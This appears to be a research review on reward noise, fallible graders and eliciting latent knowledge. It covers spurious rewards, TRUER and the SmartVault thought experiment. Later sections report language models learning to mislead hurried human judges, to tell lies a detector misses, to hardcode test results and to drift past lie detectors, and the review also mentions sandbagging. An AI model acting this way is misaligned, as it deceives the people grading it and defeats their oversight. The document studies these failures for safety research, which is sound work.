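Random noise is a mild test, because a model can't learn to cause a random error. *Checking the Checkers* describes an arithmetic experiment in which the grader wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an error-free grader. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect. Wrongful rejections can also shape behavior. When one checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

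An auditor can limit the damage but needs to intervene often. In the same experiments, preventing a collapse required an error-free grader on every second training step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### "Spurious Rewards" and its critics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose with each one.

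| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The same, but only on questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The third row is the hardest case for training with wrong keys, because every key was a mistake the model was prone to make. The gains in that row are only limited evidence that wrong keys hardly matter. They were much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, where the flawed rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the same rewards or got worse.

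Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to behavior the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training with flawed rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, so the increased use of code explains only part of the gain.

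Random rewards can make a model's likely outputs even likelier because of clipping, which limits how far an update can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 can hit either limit, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping restricts only its decreases. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so on balance the likely token gains.

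Later work disputes how much clipping explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and can't replace an informative reward. According to *Checking the Checkers*, another analysis found the clipping effect too small to carry a learning signal and found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes what the starting model can already do. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that the prompt draws out useful behavior, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce.

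The benchmark may also have inflated the gains. In a test that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had therefore probably seen many of the problems before. On a benchmark without this overlap, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on MATH-500 but suggests that the model's score before reinforcement learning was probably too low because the test format didn't suit it. If so, some of the improvement came from learning the format.

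Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels from "Spurious Rewards" by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels were correct answers written in another form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the labels and trained the same model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained with correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the box.

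The corrected result is worse for wrong keys but doesn't reverse the original. The gap between correct and wrong keys grew from 5 points in the first study to 9 in the second, and with one attempt per question the model trained on wrong keys still did better than the untrained model. With several attempts it did up to 6.1 points worse, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. The correct labels in the data also can't explain the gains from coin tosses, which used no labels.

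This narrowing happened because the wrong keys were the model's own likely mistakes, so they were easy to match. During training, the model earned 149% more reward with wrong keys than with correct ones. Its answers became less varied, and it had less incentive to explore others. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

They also tried a version of forward correction adapted to reinforcement learning. Even with the true error rates, it didn't reliably help when half the keys were wrong. The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, but these errors depended on it, as with the labels on Pomeranians. Human errors did similar damage. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original database questions than after training on the corrected ones.

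These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because random flips and a model's own mistakes are different kinds of noise. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the *Checking the Checkers* review used a Qwen model.

### When the majority supplies the key

Developers without an answer key can use the model's most common answer to each question instead, a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). When that answer is wrong, training always rewards a mistake the model already makes.

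Suppose 18 of 32 answers share one mistake, 10 are correct, and 4 are wrong in other ways. The 18 each get an advantage of +0.88, and the other 14 get −1.13, so training makes the mistake more common and the correct answer rarer.

The overall accuracy of the rewards can hide this. The same review describes a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and so correctly received no reward. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

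An answer's frequency is some evidence of whether it's right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each question. Very common answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately common answers could be either, and they caused many of the wrong rewards. A filter could drop those answers, but it couldn't identify a correct answer that appears in only a minority of samples.

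### TRUER's asymmetric reward

*TRUER* trains a second model to decide when the majority is wrong. This scoring model reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a short justification, and gives the solution a score from 0 to 9. The researchers train it on a small set of questions with known answers, which act as the auditor. Let *p* be the score divided by 9, and let *c* be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

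1 − 2(*p* − *c*)²,

less 0.1 if the score contradicts the justification. If every solution counted equally, the model would do best to report its actual estimate of the probability that the solution is correct.

But the solutions don't count equally. The training gives wrong majorities and correct minorities three times the priority of the other two categories. It also adjusts for how many examples each category has, so the weights on single examples differ by more than that:

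| Category | Examples | Priority | Weight per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct | 1,621 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Majority, wrong | 440 | 3 | 3.11 |
| Minority, correct | 153 | 3 | 8.94 |
| Minority, wrong | 1,434 | 1 | 0.32 |

After this training, the researchers freeze the scoring model and use it to correct TTRL's rewards. If the scoring model gives the most common answer a score of at least 5, that answer becomes the key. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If it rejects both, every answer gets a reward of 0 and the model being trained learns nothing from the question.

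One problem asked for the smallest integer at which √(*x* − 1)/(*x* − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but most of the model's answers were 3. TRUER rejected 3 and rewarded 1, and by the end of training 24 of 32 answers were correct, whereas with ordinary TTRL all 32 were 3.

TRUER beat TTRL in all nine combinations of model and test that the researchers tried. These are four of them, with the share of single answers that were correct:

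| Model and test | TTRL (%) | TRUER (%) | Correct keys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 56.1 | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC 2023 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 88.2 |

Part of TRUER's advantage over TTRL comes from extra computation. When TTRL ran for about as many GPU-hours as TRUER, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.1% on AMC 2023, nearly the same as with TRUER. Llama got slightly worse with the extra TTRL training, so extra computation doesn't explain TRUER's advantage on that model.

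The asymmetric weights may not have contributed much either. On AMC 2023, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.2% with a scoring model that had no special training. The trained scoring model helped more on AIME 2024 (24.8% against 23.0%), but no experiment separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the training in general.

### What the extra weight does to the scores

Suppose a majority answer is 70% likely to be correct, and wrong majorities count three times as much as correct ones. A scoring model that directly maximizes the weighted reward chooses *p* to maximize

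0.7 × [1 − 2(*p* − 1)²] + 3 × 0.3 × [1 − 2*p*²].

The maximum is where 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.9*p*, so *p* = 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44. This corresponds to a score of 4, so the model does best to reject an answer it considers 70% likely to be right. It should accept a majority answer only if that probability exceeds 75%, which is equivalent to the contradiction threshold for a bonus of 2. With the per-example weights from the table, which differ by a factor of 11, the best *p* for the same answer would be 0.17.

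The distortion instead raises the scores of rare answers. A minority answer that is 30% likely to be correct would get a score of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, and the scoring model would accept it.

TRUER applies the weights after GRPO has rescaled the rewards within each group of judgments, so it doesn't maximize this sum directly, and the actual scores may not match these figures. The scoring model's input also doesn't indicate whether an answer came from the majority. Across all four categories, correct and incorrect solutions have the same total weight, so the scores should shift only to the extent that the model can predict how common an answer is.

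The paper calls the scores "learned ratings rather than calibrated probabilities". It measures how often the scoring model accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, but not whether, for example, answers with a score of 7 are right about 78% of the time. Those measurements show some over-correction. On a fixed set of 92,160 answers, TRUER reduced rewarded wrong answers from 4,012 to 1,081, but increased unrewarded correct answers from 1,088 to 2,284.

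Leaving a doubtful case out is safer than overruling it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used two language models as graders and gave an answer zero advantage if they disagreed strongly about it. This affected about 5% of the answers and raised the trained model's score on medical questions to 0.347, compared with 0.339 with the best single grader. This method can't catch a mistake that both graders make.

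### Extra reward for detecting incorrect statements

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model with extra reward for detecting errors. The model read answers to search-engine questions, together with supporting documents, and judged whether each sentence in an answer was correct, separately from whether it agreed with the documents. For example, if a document says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, an answer saying that Orwell wrote it in 1949 seems to follow the document but is wrong, because he wrote the book in 1948.

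Annotators had marked about 87% of the answers as correct, so a model could do well by approving nearly everything. Ma and colleagues therefore gave an extra reward for correctly predicting the label "incorrect" and an extra penalty for missing it. Reinforcement learning consistently beat plain fine-tuning only when it included these extra terms. Rewarding all correct predictions equally made the model worse at finding incorrect sentences as training went on.

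The F1 score, which combines the share of incorrect sentences the model finds with the share of the sentences it flags that are actually incorrect, improved only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.345. The extra reward was for predicting the rarer of the labelers' two labels, not for contradicting the labelers. If a labeler wrongly marked a sentence "incorrect", the model earned the extra reward by repeating that mistake.

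## A thought experiment: can rewards tell truth from a good prediction of the grader?

When an auditor is wrong, a reward for catching errors goes to a model that repeats the auditor's mistake. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a thought experiment that shows the extent of this problem.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its locks, sensors and other devices. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge some of these forecast videos, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for plans whose videos look good.

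Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the forecast video would look perfect. But the predictor must have accounted for the fake or the picture, because otherwise it couldn't have forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond.

To get at this information, the researchers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple plans where they can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly about plans they can't follow. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

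- The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the room.
- The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the forecast video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the video would fool a person, it answers that the diamond is safe.

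The direct translator answers truthfully, and the human simulator gives the answer it predicts the grader would give. If people mislabel a video that fooled them, the human simulator matches the label and the direct translator doesn't. If people never make a mistake, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post about the report, says that training then favors neither reporter.

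Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a coherent situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on rewards needs four premises:

1. The model knows something that its grader doesn't.
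2. The model can predict the grader's verdicts, including some of the mistaken ones.
3. The reward depends only on the model's answer and the grader's verdict.
4. Training produces the behavior that earns the most reward.

If all four hold, the model will predict the grader wherever the grader makes predictable mistakes. If the training data contain no such mistakes, the rewards don't determine whether the model learns to tell the truth or to predict the grader.

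**Knowledge.** If the predictor overlooks the theft, a wrong answer about the diamond is an ordinary mistake, and no reward could get the right answer out of it. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge exactly, but they consider only clear cases, in which the question concerns something concrete, the model understands how people use the words, and its forecasts depend on the fact in question. A predictor that forecasts a convincing video because it expects a convincing fake meets all three conditions.

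The premise that a model can predict its grader's errors holds only for systematic errors, and the evidence on how readily models learn those is mixed. In OpenAI's experiments, larger student models copied fewer of a weak labeler's errors than smaller ones did, but they copied nearly all of them when the prompt contained the labeler's opinion. A predictor of human affairs would need a good model of people anyway, and a reporter could reuse that model to predict the grader.

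The premise about what the reward depends on holds for answer keys, raters and asymmetric rewards. Developers can avoid it by also penalizing something about the model's internal computation, or by comparing its answers across many questions. Most attempts to solve the SmartVault problem do one or the other.

The weakest premise is that training produces a model that earns the maximum reward. Training changes a model in small steps, and it can settle on behavior that earns less. In reinforcement learning, a model that never tries to please a mistaken grader is never rewarded for doing so. Critics of the report have therefore argued that rewards for honesty could work even if they were only usually correct, because they might strengthen an honest way of answering that the model already has. The objection is sound, so the conclusion depends on where the model starts and how often it happens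 to give answers that the grader wrongly rewards.

### What a bonus for contradiction changes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the labels on 100 of them are wrong. An auditor corrects 80 of the wrong labels, accepts the other 20, and never overturns a correct label. An answer that matches the auditor's verdict earns 1 point, plus a bonus *b* if it contradicts the label. Any other answer earns nothing. The model can determine the correct answer to every question and perfectly predict both the label and the auditor's verdict.

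| Strategy | Rewarded agreements | Rewarded contradictions | Total reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the labeler | 920 | 0 | 920 | 900 |
| Answer truthfully | 900 | 80 | 980 + 80*b* | 1,000 |
| Predict the auditor | 920 | 80 | 1,000 + 80*b* | 980 |

Predicting the labeler is the worst strategy even without a bonus, because the auditor has corrected most of the wrong labels. It trails truthful answering by 60 points, and a bonus of 2 widens the gap to 220. But predicting the auditor beats truthful answering by 20 points whatever the size of the bonus, since both strategies earn the bonus on the same 80 questions and the truthful model loses a point on each of the 20 wrong labels that the auditor accepted.

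Penalties make this worse. In an online discussion of the report, one reader suggested awarding 1 point for agreeing with a correct label and 10 for contradicting a wrong one, and deducting 1,000 for any mistake. The reader assumed the auditor was always right, in which case truthful answering and predicting the auditor would score the same. With the 20 errors above, predicting the auditor scores 1,720 points and truthful answering scores −18,300.

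A bonus does have some effect when the auditor's mistakes are hard to predict. Suppose the model knows that a label is wrong and sees a probability *q* that the auditor will miss it. Contradicting the label earns (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*) on average, and agreeing with it earns *q*. Agreeing pays better only if

*q* > (1 + *b*)/(2 + *b*),

which is 50% without a bonus, 75% with a bonus of 2, and 90% with a bonus of 8. So a large bonus discourages the model from playing along with a mistake it only suspects the auditor will make. The price, again, is over-correction. And if the auditor misses one wrong label in five at random, *q* is always 20% and the truthful answer pays best anyway.

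Developers could also find the auditor's 20 errors and remove those questions from training. Predicting the labeler then earns 900 points, and each of the other two strategies earns 980 + 80*b*. Which of those two the model learns now depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The difference matters later, when the model answers new questions that the auditor would get wrong.

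### A ladder of better evaluators

A better auditor, who missed only 5 wrong labels, would reduce the advantage for prediction from 20 points to 5. In a contest the Center held in early 2022, several entrants proposed extending this idea by training a model on the verdicts of increasingly careful evaluators until it extrapolated to the truth.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes how this training could fail. Suppose training uses evaluators 1 to 10. The model might learn to predict the answers of an imaginary evaluator 15, who is more careful than any of them but still fallible. If that is easier than direct translation (reporting what the model itself knows), nothing in the training favors the truth, and the model will give a wrong answer whenever a trick would fool evaluator 15.

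Developers could tell the model which evaluator produced each verdict, and reward it for reproducing the weaker evaluators' mistakes too. A model that always predicted evaluator 15 would then do badly. But a model could still learn how the verdicts depend on the evaluator's number. If asked for the verdict of evaluator 1,000, who has never existed, that model might answer arbitrarily.

The reader who suggested the −1,000 penalty had a similar series of evaluators in mind. Training would start with an evaluator who is very easy to fool, punish the model severely for exploiting that evaluator's mistakes, and repeat this with slightly stronger evaluators up to number 100, at human level. The reader hoped the model would learn never to deceive anyone. Others replied that a model punished for matching evaluator 1 would learn to match evaluator 2. After a few rounds, it might learn to aim several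 steps ahead, and a strategy of predicting evaluator 100 would never fail.

The reader then proposed making the grader harder to predict by having a random committee of 50 out of 100 experts grade each answer. The model would still earn the most reward, on average, by giving the answer that most committees would give, so it wouldn't matter that the roughly 10²⁹ possible committees are too many to simulate. If most of the experts share a misconception, that answer is wrong.

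Christiano and colleagues had already considered stronger evaluators for the SmartVault. One option is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that predicts the observer's answer would not match the operator's label. A reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses would match it, but without using what the predictor knows. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

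AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues answer that this might take far more computation than training the predictor. In their worst case, people never catch up with the predictor. Building a series of better evaluators can still be worthwhile, because a model that predicts the best evaluator will nearly always be right on questions that evaluator can judge.

### Removing the errors that favor prediction

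In the report's appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful than the SmartVault story suggests. They think several measures could bring the number of harmful errors close to zero.

Developers can compare the model's answer with an alternative and penalize the model only if people are confident that its answer is worse, instead of rewarding an exact match with a person's answer. In the 1,000-question example, suppose the auditor declines to judge 50 questions, including 18 of the 20 the auditor would have gotten wrong. The advantage of predicting the auditor then falls from 20 points to 2.

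A second AI model can raise caveats about how a person's confident judgment might be wrong. If the caveats make the person unsure, the question is dropped from training. This should work best on the errors that a model can foresee, which matter most here, because foreseeing a person's mistake requires some understanding of how it arises. But a sufficiently capable critic might talk people out of every judgment. Christiano and colleagues hope that methods such as debate between AI systems would prevent that.

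If a few labels determine whether the model learns to answer truthfully or to predict people, those labels should have an unusually large effect on its answers in cases where the two strategies differ. Developers can estimate each training example's effect on those answers, then recheck or discard the most influential examples. This takes much less work than checking every label with the same care.

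A model that learns from fewer examples also helps. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably produce no errors. With a billion examples, the error rate would have to be below one in a billion.

The errors don't have to disappear if the model already leans toward truthful answers. Suppose this lean is worth 5 points in the 1,000-question example. Predicting the auditor then wins if the auditor makes 20 predictable mistakes, but loses to truthful answering if there are only 2. At that lower error rate, 10,000 questions would again produce 20 mistakes, and prediction would win if the lean were still worth only 5 points. Christiano had warned earlier in 2021 that even a small advantage for prediction wins out if the dataset is large enough.

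Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, puts much more weight on labeling errors. Christiano and colleagues describe Yudkowsky as tentatively optimistic about handling the problem in the machine learning of the time, but not in much more powerful systems. In Yudkowsky's version, a person called User2 presses a button to label each case, and the best possible account of the labels "will always pass through User2", because that person's judgment produces them. On one reading, a powerful enough model would learn how labels are produced in general, mistakes included, even if its training sample happened to be perfect, so cleaning the data wouldn't help much.

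Both sides agree that predicting the grader earns more reward than telling the truth if the grader's predictable errors remain. Christiano and colleagues prioritize inductive bias because a model could learn to predict people even from perfect data, and because a bias toward truth would make training more tolerant of some errors.

### Making prediction the costlier solution

Developers can try to create such a bias by penalizing complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a description of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the predictor is small, the dictionary should be simpler than the description. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the description stays the same size, in which case the penalty would eventually favor the human simulator.

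A cleverer approach is to penalize a reporter for relying on results that come late in the predictor's computation, because the predictor has to compute whether a thief took the diamond before it can forecast what the camera will show afterward. This fails if a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is safe, so the penalty favors a reporter that says what people will believe.

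Christiano's earlier proposal measures complexity in bits, where each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability. Suppose the model's picture of the world takes *N* bits. That picture already includes people, so predicting their answers takes 1,000 more. Answering honestly takes 10,000 more because the model's concepts must also be connected to ordinary words. A learner that prefers simple solutions will therefore predict people's answers.

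The proposal lets the honest answers pay for themselves. The learner first chooses both ways of answering, together with the half of its world picture that leaves out how people answer questions. It then fills in the rest, subject to the condition that people's answers match the honest ones on a set of trusted questions. If only one in 2¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of people has them using words correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits. The total cost is

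(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000,

the same as for predicting people alone.

To break this tie, the trainers add questions that ordinary labelers get wrong but a slower, more careful process gets right. Predicting ordinary labelers now fits the data badly. If predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, that strategy takes *N* + 2,000 bits in total, which is 1,000 more than honest answering. The corrected labels do more than a bonus can, because a model that predicts its graders now needs a more complicated solution.

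The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. It holds only if the careful process is harder to predict than ordinary labelers and its labels contain no errors that the model can recognize. Christiano soon found a harder case, which became the SmartVault's human simulator. In that case, reasoning as a person would is simpler than translating, even for a model that has no other need to represent people. The proposal doesn't seem to handle this case.

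### The prize proposals

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Center gave 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample published so far, and the Center then described new counterexamples to the winners. These are four of the prizewinning ideas:

| Proposal | Why it should favor the direct translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
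|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI | Truthful answers carry more of the predictor's information | It hides information in details that people can't check |
| Penalize abrupt changes in the answers | As tampering gets faster, the human simulator's answer flips once the camera can no longer catch it | The predictor's own representation may be abrupt, as when inserting "not" reverses a sentence |
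| Penalize use of many parts of the predictor | The human simulator needs everything that determines the video | Fewer parts may settle what people will believe than what is true |
| Train reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Small updates should preserve an honest start | The predictor may adopt a new way of representing the world, for which simulating people is easier |

Some of these counterexamples are contrived. For the first proposal to fail after simple fixes, the reporter has to find an efficient code that passes consistency checks, which the Alignment Research Center treats as a substantial further assumption. The results therefore show that nobody had found a penalty that works for every possible predictor, but not that the proposals would fail on a real model.

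For immediate use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that predicts what people would say is unlikely to report tampering that people wouldn't notice, so even one warning deserves attention. The method works only if at least one reporter is honest about the plan being checked.

At the time, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. The researchers were most interested in examining *why* a reporter's answers fit together. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is consistent, while a human simulator searches for a consistent story to explain the video. The Alignment Research Center later published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on how to reason without a full proof by treating quantities as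 unrelated until an argument connects them. The center described this open problem as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

### Whether truth is the easier thing to learn

Many researchers expect models to learn to tell the truth even when predicting the grader would earn the same reward. Christiano reports in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that a large share of optimists about AI safety expect to find a way to get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the training. On this view, "answer as well as you can" is a simpler rule than "work out what the grader thinks and say that".

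*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that a model trained on a perfect set of questions that people can answer should learn to work out the answers rather than predict what people think. The model has to reason about the questions either way, and predicting what people think would add a step without improving any answer. The post concedes that real datasets contain human biases, and that the more of these biases a model sees, the more likely it is to learn to predict people.

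Pretraining could strengthen either tendency, because a language model that learned about the world by predicting what people write may already have a habit of answering honestly, an ability to imitate a particular person's mistakes, or both.

Predicting a grader is also harder in practice than in the 1,000-question example. The model has to guess who is checking, what they can see and how careful they are, which a truthful model doesn't need to do. With a bonus of 2, going along with suspected mistakes earns more reward than answering truthfully only if the guesses are right more than three times in four. Varied graders and unfamiliar situations would make the guesses less accurate, except about misconceptions that nearly everyone shares.

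*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a model's reports about its own conduct. It describes how OpenAI researchers train a model to add a "confession" after its main answer and reward the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its reward for the task even if it admits the cheating, so it gains nothing by hiding it. The researchers hypothesize that this will teach models to confess as honestly as they can. Separating the rewards removes one motive for lying, but someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. If the judge wrongly believes the model didn't cheat, a false denial could earn more reward than an honest confession.

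*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also disputes the usual view that the human simulator wants to look good to people. In this account, the reporter reasons from the video much as a person would and never consults the predictor. It fails on hard questions because it can't answer them, and giving it an honest objective wouldn't help. Christiano and colleagues' description partly fits this reading, since their human simulator reproduces human reasoning and needs no motive. But the system as a whole still contains the information about the theft, and the people asking still get the wrong answer.

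If a reporter answers wrongly because it relies only on the video, rewarding it for correcting careless labelers may just teach it to examine the video more carefully. It could then contradict many wrong labels, always correctly, and still miss a theft that leaves no trace on the video. For it to catch such a theft, training would have to connect its answers to the information inside the predictor.

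## Experiments with lie detectors and fallible judges

The SmartVault argument shows that training on fallible judgments can produce a model that says what people will believe, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with real judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to win approval, then checked whether the models had become more accurate or only more convincing.

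### Training for the approval of hurried judges

One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People are too slow to grade every answer during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, these were two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's preferences between chatbot replies. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

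The researchers then had 35 people judge the answers and 10 students judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after the training.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
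| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less, so the faulty rewards seem to have caused the problem.

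A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributes much of the effect in the question-answering results to major bugs. The training software cut the passages so short that, by an AI model's estimate, almost nine in ten no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The model being trained usually couldn't know the right answer, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing.

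They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the language model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the language model learned little, though it still didn't trade accuracy for reward. So the original result may also have depended on the older model or its prompt.

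The original researchers replied that many developers cut long texts, and that people short of time can't check a long passage either. The second point is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, but not from the model answering the question. The re-examination covered only one of the three setups and didn't use human judges. It also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but didn't show that this explains the result there. The programming result is now the better evidence that training for approval can mislead people.

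### A lie detector that informs the labeler

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, avoided this problem by putting the truth in the prompt. Each of their 65,000 examples has background facts, a question, and two replies, one of which contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

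Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train the detector, a simple classifier that took the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as input. For the rest, a simulated labeler chose between the two replies. The labeler valued a truthful reply at 1, a lie that the detector caught at −1, and a lie that the detector missed at 2, so it preferred the lie unless the detector caught it.

Let *s* be the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. A model that lies without knowing which lies the detector will catch earns an average of

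2(1 − *s*) − *s* = 2 − 3*s*.

Lying earns more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if the detector's sensitivity, *s*, is below one third. But a model that can tell which lies the detector will miss does better by telling them at any sensitivity below 100%.

Three of the trained models show how much the results varied:

| Training method | Detector's sensitivity | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
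| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, which has the model try out its own replies, the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector's sensitivity fell below about 70 to 75%. At 70% sensitivity, lying blindly would earn an average reward of −0.1, but the detector almost never caught these models, which had evidently learned which lies it would miss. They were predicting the grader even though they had the correct answer in the prompt.

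Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of replies, so the model never tries out its own lies during training. The DPO-trained model lied somewhat more as the detector got weaker, but less than 25% of the time at realistic detector sensitivities. Cundy and Gleave suggest that it learned the labeler's general preference for lies without learning to tailor its lies to the detector.

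GRPO also penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. When the lie detector's sensitivity was near 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. At about 91% sensitivity, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Llama was already fairly honest, and Cundy and Gleave warn that results could differ for a model that wasn't.

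Raising the detector's sensitivity from about 68% to 91% increased the share of truthful replies it wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 1%, a small drawback given the benefit to honesty. However, a better reward model generally produced more deception at the same sensitivity. This fits the SmartVault argument, because a reward that follows the grader's verdicts more closely also reproduces more of its mistakes.

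The experiment used simulated labelers and one dataset. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 follow-up, uses a more natural setting, programming tasks in which a model can cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. Some models stayed honest, and others deceived without triggering the detector. A model's activations could also drift during reinforcement learning until the detector stopped working, even if training didn't penalize detected lies. A large enough penalty for detected deception, combined with strong regularization toward the original model, reliably produced honest models.

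### How reliable current detectors are

A detector that catches 90% of lies in one dataset may miss most lies of another kind. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies from open models in 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, flattery, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They fine-tuned models on half of the lie types to say whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half.

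The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truthful statement, which is 0.5 for guessing. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 for the lie types used in training, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

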